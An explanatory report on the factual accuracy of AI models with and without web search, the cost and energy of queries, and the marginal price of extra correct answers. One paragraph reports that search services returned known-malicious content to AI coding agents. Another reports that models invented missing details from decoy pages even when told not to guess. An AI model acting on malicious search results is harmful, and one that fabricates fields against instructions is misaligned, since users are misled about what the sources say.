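2. **Fetch.** A search service returns pages. They may be out of date, irrelevant or malicious, or the model may be unable to open the best one.
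3. **Read.** The software keeps the passages that look most relevant, and the model looks for the answer in them. The software may drop the passage that matters, or the model may pick out a similar but wrong detail.
4. **Answer.** The model writes its reply and may add claims that the pages don't support.

A model that chooses when to search must first detect that it lacks a fact. In a side experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models were more likely to decline to answer when asked about invented artworks and papers than about real but little-known ones. They suggest that a model has seen a little information about the real ones, enough to prompt a guess. That information could also lead a model to skip a search it needs.

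Malicious pages are a risk mainly for programs that act on what they find. In *Every Major Search API Fed AI Coding Agents Malicious Content, Benchmark Finds*, Faisal (2026) reports on a test by AIR Research Lab, which belongs to a security company. The lab sent 4,719 ordinary programming queries to eight search services. Every service returned content already known to be malicious, in 0.8% to 2.2% of searches depending on the service.

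*Calling the AI bluff* (Earn Honest Dollar, 2026) reports a small September 2026 test of the reading step alone. Earn Honest Dollar, a marketplace for AI agents, gave 16 models web pages with one detail missing and a decoy in its place. A page might show an old price but no current one, or name a fact-checker but no author. The models filled in the missing detail 71% of the time. When the prompt told them to leave absent fields empty and not to guess, they still filled it in 20% of the time.

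Price was a poor guide to which models read carefully. With the instruction, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each made 5 errors on 36 pages, but the full run cost half a cent with Luna and 11 cents with Sonnet. The decoys make this test harder than ordinary reading, and 36 pages are too few to rank models with similar scores. On easier material, the leading models have become hard to tell apart. The company Vectara, which measures how often models add claims that a supplied document doesn't support, introduced harder documents after the top scores on its leaderboard bunched together.

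### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to remain difficult for models that can search the web. It has 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another model reads each conversation and asks two follow-up questions, so the model under test replies three times. The instructions require the tested model to give a citation for every factual claim.

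An automated judge splits the replies into single claims, looks up the cited sources and reads the full text where it can. It checks whether each source exists as described and supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination, even if it is true but has the wrong citation, so the term is broader here than elsewhere. For programming, the judge flags a whole reply if its code installs, imports or calls something that does not exist.

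The first column of results shows the effect of moving from Anthropic's cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 to its stronger Claude Opus 4.5, both without search. The other two columns show the effect of adding search to one model.

| Hallucination rate | Haiku 4.5 → Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, without → with search | GPT-5.2-thinking, without → with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 67.1% → 44.8% | 44.8% → 33.0% | 33.5% → 35.6% |
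| Research papers | 92.9% → 84.0% | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 95.7% → 85.6% | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
| Programming | 62.5% → 25.7% | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
| Average | 79.5% → 60.0% | 60.0% → 30.2% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

Search helped most with research papers and medical guidelines, where the answers depend on the contents of particular documents. A stronger model helped little there without search. In law and programming, moving from Haiku to Opus removed more errors than adding search to Opus. Search and a stronger model therefore fix partly different errors, so one can't simply replace the other.

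In two of the eight comparisons, the rate was higher with search, by 2 points for GPT-5.2-thinking in law and by 3 for Opus in programming. Each figure is based on at most 1,500 claims or 600 replies, so differences this small could be due to chance. They are weak evidence that search does harm, but they show that it doesn't always help.

A model can cite a real source that doesn't support its claim. For research papers, Fan and colleagues report this failure separately from faulty references. The share of claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them is the total share of failed claims minus the share with a faulty reference.

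| Research papers, without → with search | Faulty reference | Real source that doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28% → 6% | about 47% → 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% → 7% | about 45% → 23% |

Search removed most of the faulty references, but GPT-5.2-thinking misreported real sources almost as often as it did without search. One reason may be that the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. Claude Opus cited more encyclopaedic sources and GPT more research papers. Fan and colleagues think this probably explains the difference between the two models. Opus may therefore have done better because its sources were easier to read, not because it read them more carefully.

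Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared later in the conversation. Hallucination rates rose with each turn in the three subjects that required citations, but fell in programming as the follow-up questions became narrower.

The judge makes mistakes too. On about 120 claims, it agreed with two human annotators' joint verdict 97% of the time on whether the reference was correct, but only 88% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. A gap of a few points between two models may therefore be due to judge error, but Opus's fall from 60% to 30% is much too large to explain that way.

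### Small models with search against large ones without

SimpleQA is close to a best case for search, because each question has one short answer that a good query can find. GPT-5-thinking with search scored 95.1%. About 3% of the questions are faulty, so there is hardly any room for improvement. The questions and answers are also public, so a search could turn up the answer key.

OpenAI published a more informative comparison alongside GPT-5, using longer answers. *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* cover the same five reasoning models on the same tests. LongFact-Objects asks for detailed answers on well-documented subjects, and FActScore asks for biographies. The rate is the share of claims that are false.

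| Browsing off → on | LongFact-Objects | FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.4% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 1.8% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 3.1% → 1.9% | 7.8% → 2.1% |
| o3 | 7.9% → 5.1% | 24.2% → 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 9.6% → 4.1% | 37.7% → 5.1% |

On biographies, the smallest GPT-5 model with search made fewer false claims than the largest without it, 2.1% against 3.7%. On LongFact-Objects, the largest model without search did better, 1.4% against 1.9%, because it had already learned these subjects well. Search had a bigger effect with the older models, o3 and o4-mini. Without search, o4-mini made far more errors about people than the larger o3, but with search it made slightly fewer.

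Search didn't make up for differences in training. On both tests, o3 had a higher error rate with browsing than gpt-5-thinking had without it. A buyer who adds search to an old model could therefore get more false claims than one who switches to a better-trained model without search. The error rates don't reflect how many claims each model made.

When a task requires many searches, a newer model can cost more without answering more questions correctly. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard lists o3 at 38.8% accuracy for $15.15 and GPT-5 at 35.2% for about $41, both using the same browsing software. However, in a post collected in Princeton's *Latest updates and insights from the HAL community on Twitter*, Peter Kirgis reported that GPT-5 guessed less often than o3 and that a larger share of the answers it gave were right.

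### What a search adds to the cost of a query

The fee for one search is small. Hugging Face's *Firecrawl (default)* gives one search service's accuracy as 95.3% on 300 unpublished questions about the news, with GPT-5.6 Terra reading the pages, at $5.24 per 1,000 correct answers. Hugging Face's *Linkup (depth=fast · outputType=searchResults)* gives 96.7% and $5.17 for a rival service. Multiplying each cost by the accuracy gives almost exactly $5 per 1,000 questions for both services, which looks like a flat fee of half a cent per search that excludes the cost of running the model.

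The text a search returns can cost more than the search itself. HalluHard's judge keeps about 1,500 words of evidence for each claim, or roughly 2,000 tokens. Willison (2026) reports in *GPT‑6 Astra* that the model costs $10 per million input tokens, so those 2,000 tokens add 2 cents per claim. With GPT-6 Sol, at $2 per million, they add 0.4 cents.

Repeated searches cost more than their number suggests. A model usually has to process all the earlier results again before it writes its next query or its answer. If each search adds t tokens, then k searches in a row add:

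extra input tokens = t × k(k + 1) / 2

At this rate, one search adds 2,000 tokens and five add 30,000. The table assumes a short question and 1,000 output tokens, including reasoning, regardless of how many searches the model makes.

| Cost in US cents | Search fees | Extra input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, no search | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol, one search | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
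| GPT-6 Sol, five searches | 2.5 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 9.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, no search | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one search | 0.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, five searches | 2.5 | 30.0 | 5.0 | 37.5 |

On these assumptions, Sol costs less than Astra answering from memory if it runs up to three searches, and more if it runs four or more. Sol would lose its cost advantage after fewer searches if it read whole web pages instead of selected passages, and after more searches if the provider discounted text it had already processed.

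Searching also makes the user wait. If each query depends on the last result, the searches have to run one after another, so five searches require five requests to the search service and six runs of the model. A larger model that knows the answer needs only one run.

### Should tests of accuracy allow search?

AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA normally run without search, and a common objection is that they test a product few people use. Chatbots can search, developers train their models to do it, and users care whether an answer is right, not whether it came from memory. SimpleQA supports this objection, since GPT-4o's score of 38% from memory did not predict how well a version of it would do with search. Testing memory makes even less sense for news, because no model, however large, can recall events that happened after its training.

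Defenders of memory tests reply that an agent, a program that carries out many steps on its own, can't look up every fact it relies on. Ten replies checked by HalluHard's judge contained about 120 claims, or 12 each. At half a cent per search and 2,000 tokens per claim, checking 12 claims would cost about 11 cents with Sol and 30 cents with Astra, before any output. Astra's answer in the example above cost 5 cents.

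That is expensive but needn't be prohibitive. Fan and colleagues paid only about 11 cents in search fees for all 120 claims because they used a cheaper search service. Their judge ran on GPT-5-mini, a small model. Delay may be the greater obstacle for an agent, which often can't take its next step until the last one has been checked.

Defenders also argue that a model needs knowledge to search well. A legal assistant model can't search for a doctrine by name if the doctrine was missing from its training data, and a model with no background in a subject may fail to detect that a page is out of date. The evidence for this is indirect. With browsing on, gpt-5-thinking-nano made about twice as many false claims as the two larger GPT-5 models, which had identical rates. Some background knowledge seems to help, but its benefit may level off well below the size of the largest models. Nano's higher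 error rate could also come from being worse at reading the pages it finds.

A score with search depends on both the model and the search engine, so it is harder to tell what a buyer is paying for. The search test in Google's FACTS benchmark, for example, uses the Brave search engine. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* credits Google with keeping some questions private, but notes that Google's own model leads the ranking and that real newsroom work is messier than the test. A company that already has a search system would learn more by running a few hundred of its own questions through it, once with a cheap model and once with an expensive one.

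## What does a query cost in money and energy?

At the list prices of early December 2026, a short factual answer from GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 costs about half a cent. If the model first writes 5,000 reasoning tokens, the same answer costs about 20 cents. Most published figures put an ordinary chat query at roughly 0.3 watt-hours of electricity, while a long reasoning answer can use 10 or 20 watt-hours. The prices are exact but a poor guide to what a provider spends. The energy figures are mostly estimates or companies' own numbers.

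### What the hardware does for each token

To produce a token, a chip multiplies numbers derived from the text so far by the model's parameters and adds up the results. Each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so:

operations per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

Kimi K3, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, according to the company's *Kimi K3*. At roughly two operations per parameter, that is about 208 billion operations per token. DeepSeek V4 Flash needs about an eighth as many because it uses only 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters (Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*).

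A chip has to fetch each parameter from memory before using it, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks inference performance, lists K3's weights as stored in a 4-bit format. At half a byte each, the active parameters come to 52 gigabytes per token. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, can read about 4.8 terabytes a second and perform about 1,000 trillion operations a second. Each K3 token would therefore take 11 milliseconds of a chip's time for reading and 0.2 milliseconds for arithmetic. K3 is too big for a single chip, but spreading it over several doesn't change the ratio.

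Providers reduce the waste by running many users' requests together (batching), so that the chip fetches each parameter once and uses it for several tokens. The table estimates the effect for K3, assuming that every parameter takes half a byte and that tokens are routed to experts at random.

| Requests in the batch | Weights read per token | Chip time for reading | Chip time for arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
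| 1 | 52 GB | 11 ms | 0.2 ms |
| 100 | 12 GB | 2.4 ms | 0.2 ms |
| 1,000 | 1.4 GB | 0.3 ms | 0.2 ms |

Batching a hundred requests together cuts the amount of memory read per token by a factor of only four or five. K3 sends each token to 16 of its 896 experts, and different tokens use different experts, so a batch of 100 would use about 84% of them. A mixture-of-experts model always saves arithmetic, but it saves much memory reading only when it serves a great many users at once. This favours large providers over a company that runs such a model for its own staff.

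The energy a query uses can depend heavily on how the model is served. For Mixtral 8x22B, an older open model, *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) cites a measurement of 0.05 watt-hours per query in a production service. The International Energy Agency, which did not assume production conditions, estimated 1.25 watt-hours for the same model, 25 times as much. The queries may have differed in length, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

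Output tokens also cost more than input tokens. A model can process all the tokens of a question in parallel, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, but it has to write output one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. Most leading providers charge five times as much for output as for input.

A long input still makes every later token more expensive. To write each token, the model refers back to intermediate results stored for the earlier text. A batch can't share these results because they belong to one user, and they take up memory that could have held other people's requests. Some newer designs limit the problem, such as K3, where 69 of the 93 attention layers (the parts that refer back) keep a summary that stays the same size however long the text becomes.

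The model writes reasoning tokens one at a time too. In a small test on a home computer's graphics card, reported in *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026), a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters used 98.6 joules per prompt, while a newer one with 4 billion parameters and reasoning switched on used 3,590 joules, or about 1 watt-hour. The larger model wrote about 3.8 times as many tokens and used about 9.5 times as much energy per token, which together account for the 36-fold difference. The models come from different generations, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but energy per token rose roughly in line with the eightfold increase in parameters.

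### What providers charge

The table shows the price of a 100-token question with a 100-token answer, first without reasoning and then with 5,000 reasoning tokens. The rates come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. Those for OpenAI's smaller models come from its previous price list. The Mistral rate comes from *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026) by Solvimon, which sells billing software. The DeepSeek rate is the off-peak price, which is half the peak price given in Merge's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*.

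| | Input, $ per million tokens | Output, $ per million tokens | Short answer, cents | With reasoning, cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 40.00 | 0.48 | 20.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 40.00 | 0.48 | 20.5 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.24 | 10.2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3.00 | 15.00 | 0.18 | 7.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.12 | 5.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 1.00 | 5.00 | 0.06 | 2.6 |
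| Mistral Large 4 (open weights) | 0.70 | 2.10 | 0.03 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open weights), off-peak | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.008 | 0.31 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.006 | 0.26 |

Reasoning for 5,000 tokens multiplies the cost of an answer by about 40, whichever model writes it, while switching from Luna to Astra multiplies it by 80. An answer from Luna with that much reasoning therefore costs about half as much as an immediate answer from Astra. Models differ in how many reasoning tokens they write for the same question, so the last column is useful for comparing rates but not for predicting bills.

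The price of using the same model also depends on how quickly the customer needs the answer. OpenAI takes 30% off the standard rate for eligible background requests that can wait up to two hours, and 40% off for those that can wait up to eight. Anthropic charges double for a mode of Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times as fast. These differences partly reflect real costs, since a provider can process less urgent requests in large batches and when demand is low.

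Repeated input is much cheaper than new input. If a request begins with text that the provider has recently processed and stored, such as a long set of instructions, OpenAI charges $0.40 per million tokens for that part with Astra instead of $8, and Anthropic charges $0.20 with Fable. OpenAI also charges $10 or $20 per million tokens to store the text for Astra, so the customer saves money only by reusing it.

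The number of tokens in the same text can vary between models. Solvimon notes that Claude models since Opus 4.7 have produced about 30% more tokens for the same text. A customer's bill can therefore rise by nearly a third even if the price per token stays the same.

### Why a price is not a cost

Open-weight models make it possible to compare what different companies charge for the same work. In September 2026, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed output from the July version of V4 Flash at $0.66 per million tokens off-peak and $1.32 at peak hours. Doubleword sells output from that version for $0.18 for immediate delivery and $0.09 for delivery within a day. The highest of these prices is almost 15 times the lowest, for identical parameters. For the newer V4.1 Flash, Merge lists nine hosts whose peak output prices range from $0.42 to $1.20.

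Hardware, batch size and electricity rates probably explain some of the spread, but prices also change when none of these has. Until the end of November, Google credited customers half of what they spent on Gemini 4 Carbon, which brought the effective price down to $2 and $10 per million tokens. That price doubled on December 1. DeepSeek also raised the price of V4 Flash, from $0.28 per million output tokens to an off-peak rate more than twice as high, although the model's size had not changed.

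The price of a query has to cover more than the chips that answer it. It may also help pay for training the next model, staff, free users and machines that sit idle at night, and a company that wants to gain customers may charge less than it spends. Solvimon argues that an open model needs as much computing as a closed one of similar size, so making the weights public removes the developer's margin but not the cost of running the model. If so, the lowest price any host charges for an open model is a rough upper limit on the cost of serving it efficiently, unless that host is selling at a loss. This comparison isn't possible for Astra, Fable or Gemini, because customers can't take the weights to a different host.

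### Falling prices and longer answers

The price of a given level of performance has fallen quickly. In March 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the price per token of matching a fixed benchmark score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimated a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Its figure may be lower partly because it used the price of running a whole benchmark, which also depends on how many tokens a model writes. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, the paper attributed a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms.

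In a more recent example, from September 2026, DeepSeek began sending requests for V4 Pro to the smaller V4.1 Flash and billing them at the lower rate, as TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) reported. By DeepSeek's account, V4.1 Flash had outperformed V4 Pro in internal and external tests. The off-peak price of output fell 70%, from $1.98 to about $0.60 per million tokens. V4.1 Flash may still be worse than V4 Pro at factual recall, where Li found that small models have hardly gained on large ones.

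The closed models have become cheaper as well. GPT-6 Sol launched with an input price 60% below GPT-5.6 Sol's launch price, and Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per token than Fable 5.1. But OpenAI also added the more expensive Astra line above Sol, so customers who always buy the company's best model have saved much less.

Longer reasoning can cancel out a lower price. At its launch in July 2026, Kimi K3 had a similar price per token to GPT-5.6 but used so many more tokens that comparable tasks cost 50% to 70% more, according to Artificial Analysis figures quoted by Solvimon. If prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, a buyer who moves from the short answer in the table to the one with 5,000 reasoning tokens will wait 1.6 to 2.3 years for the cost to return to its original level.

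Newer models don't always use more tokens, however. OpenAI's developer guide reports that GPT-6 Astra achieved stronger results in several evaluations with substantially fewer output tokens, and that its estimated cost per task was lower than that of earlier models despite its higher price per token. OpenAI sells the model and chose the evaluations, but the claim fits the evidence on factual questions, where most of the benefit of reasoning comes from the first few hundred tokens.

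### Published energy figures

The best-known figures for energy per query are close together, but they describe different things.

| Source of the figure | Watt-hours per query | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Google, August 2025 | 0.24 | The median text prompt in the Gemini apps |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, June 2025 | 0.34 | An "average" ChatGPT query |
| Microsoft Research | 0.31 | A median query |
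| Epoch AI, February 2025 | 0.3 | An outside estimate for a GPT-4o reply of about 500 tokens |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.39 estimated, 0.21 measured | Median queries to an open model without reasoning |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.6 estimated, 20.9 measured | Queries to an open reasoning model |

Google is the clearest about what its figure covers. It includes the energy used by the AI chips, the ordinary processors that support them, and machines kept in reserve, as well as the data centre's cooling and power losses. Counting only the active AI chips would have given about 0.10 watt-hours. Altman published his figure in a blog post without explaining how he calculated it, so it is unclear what equipment it covers, or whether "average" means the arithmetic mean or a typical query. None of the figures includes the energy used to train the model.

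The last two rows come from *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, which compares its own estimates with measurements from the ML.ENERGY leaderboard. The measured R1 queries averaged 11,287 output tokens, which explains most of the difference between R1 and the rest of the table. The estimate for R1 is also very uncertain, with half of the simulated queries falling between 4.3 and 21.7 watt-hours.

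Long prompts also increase the energy a query uses. Epoch AI estimated about 2.5 watt-hours for a GPT-4o query with 10,000 input tokens and about 40 watt-hours for one with 100,000. Energy use rises faster than prompt length because the model has to compare each part of the text with the parts before it. These estimates are likely too high for current systems, since Epoch AI assumed few of the shortcuts that providers now use.

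Multiplying the median energy per query by the number of queries underestimates total energy use when a few queries use most of the energy. Garland and Heneghan modelled AI use at Australian universities, with six kinds of request from general chat to deep problem solving. The tenth of requests that used the most energy accounted for about 60% of the total, so the average request in that tenth used about 13.5 times as much as the average of the others. One visible prompt can also set off several model calls that the user never sees, as when an agent plans a task and then checks its own work.

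Garland and Heneghan estimate that multiplying a "typical" energy figure per prompt by the number of visible prompts currently understates a university's electricity use for AI by a factor of about 3.4. In their most intensive scenario for 2030, the factor is about 15. They criticise a Washington Post article that compared 100 chatbot questions to heating a burrito in a microwave. At 0.3 watt-hours each, 100 questions use enough electricity to run a 1,000-watt microwave for just under two minutes. Applying the factor of 3.4 raises that to about six minutes.

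The totals are still small. A university with 20,000 students would use 17.3 megawatt-hours a year under present conditions, or less than 1 kilowatt-hour per student. The 2030 scenario raises that to about 14 kilowatt-hours, with a range from 2 to 42. The researchers had to guess at the design of closed models and the mix of requests, so the multipliers are more useful as a warning than as constants for other estimates.

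### Working out the energy of one answer

Estimating the energy Kimi K3 uses to generate a 500-token answer is one way to check the published figures. The estimate leaves out the question because it is short and takes little energy to process.

1. **Work.** 2 × 104 billion parameters × 500 tokens = 104 trillion operations.
2. **Time.** An H200 chip that achieves 10% of its peak speed performs about 100 trillion operations a second, so the answer takes 1.04 seconds of chip time.
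3. **Power.** A server with eight of these chips can draw up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip. At 70% of the maximum, which is Garland and Heneghan's assumption, that is about 890 watts. The answer therefore uses about 930 joules, or 0.26 watt-hours.
4. **Overhead.** Cooling and power losses add about 20%. Garland and Heneghan multiply by a further 1.31 to cover uneven demand, networking and spare machines. The total is 0.41 watt-hours.

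This is a little above the companies' figures, which is plausible for a model this large. With 5,000 reasoning tokens, the estimate rises to 4.5 watt-hours, close to the 4.7 in Bahi's database for a reasoning answer.

The agreement depends heavily on the 10% in the second step. Epoch AI used the same value, and the batching table implies a similar one for 100 simultaneous requests, but the true value varies with the provider, the time of day and the model. For the DeepSeek-R1 queries in the ML.ENERGY test, the same method gives about 2 watt-hours before overhead, because R1 uses only 37 billion parameters per token, but the measured figure was ten times higher. The chips in that test evidently spent far more time waiting for memory, as expected for a large mixture-of-experts model with few users.

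The home computer in the earlier test used about 1.8 joules per token to run a 4-billion-parameter model. That is almost exactly the estimate for K3 on a server, although K3 uses 26 times as many parameters for each token. A graphics card that serves one person can't spread the energy used to read the parameters across many users.

Electricity makes up very little of what customers pay. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 0.41 watt-hours costs 0.004 cents, while Moonshot charges 0.75 cents for 500 tokens of K3's output. The chips cost much more. If an H200 rents for $3 an hour, 1.04 seconds costs about 0.09 cents, which would leave Moonshot a wide margin. If the chip ran at 1% of its peak speed instead of 10%, the rent would be 0.9 cents and Moonshot would lose money on every answer. Outsiders can't tell which figure is closer to the truth unless they know how full the batches are.

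### A billion queries a day

The choice of figure matters much more at the scale of a popular chatbot. These are the totals for a billion queries a day:

| Assumption | Watt-hours per query | Average power | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's median for every query | 0.24 | 10 MW | 88 GWh |
| Altman's average | 0.34 | 14 MW | 124 GWh |
| The estimate for Kimi K3 | 0.41 | 17 MW | 150 GWh |
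| Google's median × 3.4 | 0.82 | 34 MW | 298 GWh |
| The estimate for DeepSeek-R1 for every query | 10.6 | 442 MW | 3,900 GWh |

The figure in the first row is almost certainly too low because it uses a median in place of a mean. The fourth applies a correction for Australian universities to a worldwide service, so it only indicates how large the error might be. If the estimate for R1 is right, a billion long reasoning answers a day would take less than half the output of a large nuclear reactor, which supplies about 1,000 megawatts. At the measured value of 20.9 watt-hours per answer, they would take most of it.

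Real traffic mixes ordinary chat with long reasoning. If nine queries in ten were ordinary chat using 0.34 watt-hours each and the tenth was a reasoning query using 10.6, the average would be about 1.4 watt-hours and the service would draw 57 megawatts. The reasoning answers would account for 78% of that. A provider would therefore save more energy by shortening those answers, or by sending fewer questions to long reasoning, than by making ordinary chat more efficient.

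The range in price is even wider. At list prices, a billion short answers would cost $60,000 from GPT-6 Luna and $4.8 million from GPT-6.2 Astra. A billion Astra answers a day with 5,000 reasoning tokens each would cost about $205 million a day.

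## How much accuracy does extra spending buy?

On hard factual questions, moving to a more expensive model or a higher reasoning setting costs about 2 cents to more than a dollar for each additional correct answer, and often doesn't reduce wrong answers at all. These cost estimates combine benchmark scores, list prices, and assumed or separately measured token counts. The cost per additional correct answer is usually low for the first few hundred reasoning tokens and high for the last step up to the most accurate model or setting.

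### Do higher scores cost more?

When AA-Omniscience launched, Jackson and colleagues calculated the cost of running each model on the whole question set, including reasoning tokens. Input length was the same for every model, so costs differed mainly because of prices and output length. Models with higher net scores generally cost more to run.

Claude 4.5 Haiku was an exception, with a better net score than GPT-5 at its high setting and Kimi K2 Thinking, both of which cost much more. But Haiku got that score because it declined most questions, so cost per point of net score is not a useful measure of value.

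Artificial Analysis also publishes each model's average cost per task across its Intelligence Index, a set of tests that covers office work, coding and science as well as facts. The first column below lists the costs it reported in June 2026 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and the other columns show the same models' approximate results on AA-Omniscience.

| | Cost per Index task | Correct | Wrong | Net score |
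|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.04 | 43% | 53% | −10 |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.99 | 57% | 37% | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $1.78 | at most 51% | at least 18% | at most 33 |

GPT-5.5 cost about 25 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Per 100 questions, it gave 14 more correct answers and 16 fewer wrong ones. If the same cost ratio held for factual questions, each additional correct answer would cost as much as 170 queries to V4 Pro. Opus 4.8 cost 80% more than GPT-5.5 and gave fewer correct answers, but it may have given half as many wrong ones.

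The models of late 2025 show a similar split. Running the whole Index cost $859 with GPT-5.1, $1,201 with Gemini 3 Pro and $1,498 with Claude Opus 4.5, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*. On Jackson and colleagues' list of March 2026, Gemini 3 Pro gave 18 more correct answers per 100 than GPT-5.1, but also 8 more wrong ones. Opus 4.5, the most expensive of the three, gave 8 more correct answers per 100 than GPT-5.1 and about as many wrong ones.

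Extra spending does not always raise the net score. In September 2026, the leading net scores on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard were 44 for GPT-6 Astra at high effort, 43 for Astra at the more expensive "xhigh" setting and 43 for Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that, at maximum effort, an average Index task cost $3.26 with Astra and $7.63 with Fable. The two models had the same prices per token, so most of the gap must come from how many tokens they used. Fable was more accurate, but the net score does not show this.

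Index costs are only a rough guide to the cost of a factual question. According to Artificial Analysis, AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the current Index, and many of the other tasks require an agent to work through files, sometimes for hundreds of steps. The choice of tasks greatly affects the cost. The company's later page for GPT-6 Astra lists $6.24 per task at maximum effort, nearly twice the September figure, although the price per token is the same.

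### The price of one more correct answer

A buyer choosing between two options needs the marginal cost, meaning the extra money divided by the extra benefit. If C is the cost of 100 questions, A the number of correct answers and W the number of wrong ones, moving from option 1 to option 2 costs:

- per additional correct answer: (C₂ − C₁) / (A₂ − A₁)
- per wrong answer avoided: (C₂ − C₁) / (W₁ − W₂)

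The table applies this to three changes of model and two changes of reasoning effort. The figures for the changes of model are based on 1,000 output tokens per question, including reasoning, and exclude the short input. The GPT-5 figures are based on the roughly 480 reasoning tokens that Zhao and colleagues measured at low effort, an assumed eight times as many at high effort, and a price of $10 per million tokens. A dash means the change brought no benefit of that kind.

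| Change | Extra cost per 100 questions | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Per additional correct answer | Per wrong answer avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (July) → V4 Pro | $0.13 | +6 | 0 | 2 cents | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon → Claude Fable 5.1 | $3.00 | +9 | +17 | 32 cents | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash → Claude Opus 4.5 | $2.20 | −8 | −10 | – | 22 cents |
| GPT-5, minimal → low effort | $0.48 | +9 | −15 | 5 cents | 3 cents |
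| GPT-5, low → high effort | $3.34 | +3 | +1 | $1.04 | – |

Only raising effort from minimal to low improved both measures. It was also cheap. The next step up in effort cost about 20 times as much per additional correct answer, a ratio that doesn't depend on the token price because both steps use the same model.

Among the current leaders, Fable 5.1 costs 2.5 times as much per token as Gemini 4 Carbon. Each additional correct answer costs 32 cents and comes with nearly two additional wrong ones. That can still be a reasonable purchase for a customer who checks every answer, but one who can't check pays more for a less reliable model.

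The estimates depend heavily on the assumed token counts. If Fable wrote 2,000 tokens per question and Carbon 1,000, each additional correct answer would cost about 85 cents instead of 32. Artificial Analysis now charts each model's average cost per AA-Omniscience task, divided into input, cached, reasoning and answer tokens, with a line through the best-value models. That chart is a better basis for choosing between two models than an assumed token count.

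Other models on the March 2026 list also gained little from their highest settings. GPT-5 mini gave 2 more correct answers per 100 at high effort than at medium, but 8 more wrong ones. GPT-5.2 gave 6 more correct answers at "xhigh" than at medium, but 7 more wrong ones, so its net score barely changed. Claude Opus 4.5 gained more from switching reasoning on, with 5 more correct answers and 12 fewer wrong ones.

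Li found much the same in his test of obscure facts. Across 30 pairs of models with and without reasoning, reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 percentage points, and in 12 pairs it didn't help. Most of OpenAI's "Pro" versions, which use more computing on each answer, were only about 1 point more accurate than the ordinary versions. GPT-5.4 Pro gained 5.5 points, but Li treats that result with caution. A buyer who pays for a Pro version is probably paying for better reasoning, because it seems to add little factual knowledge.

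### What the scaling laws imply for cost

Larger models recall more facts, but accuracy rises with the logarithm of their size, so each equal gain requires multiplying the parameters again. Among the 52 dense models in Li's data, a tenfold increase in size added 15.1 percentage points. A gain of g points therefore multiplies the size by:

10^(g / 15.1)

In a dense model, compute per token grows by the same factor. The table lists cost in units of one query to the original model, assuming that cost is proportional to compute.

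| Gain in accuracy | Size and computing per token | Cost of each additional correct answer in this step |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 points | 4.6 times the original | 36 queries |
| Next 10 points | 21 times | 165 queries |
| Next 10 points | 97 times | 760 queries |

Getting one more correct answer per 100 questions requires a dense model about 16% larger, which raises the cost of answering those questions by about 16%. These percentages hold at any model size, but each query costs more on a larger model, so the extra correct answer does too. The calculation excludes the cost of training the larger model, and it applies to the average across all seven levels of obscurity in Li's test, not to each level.

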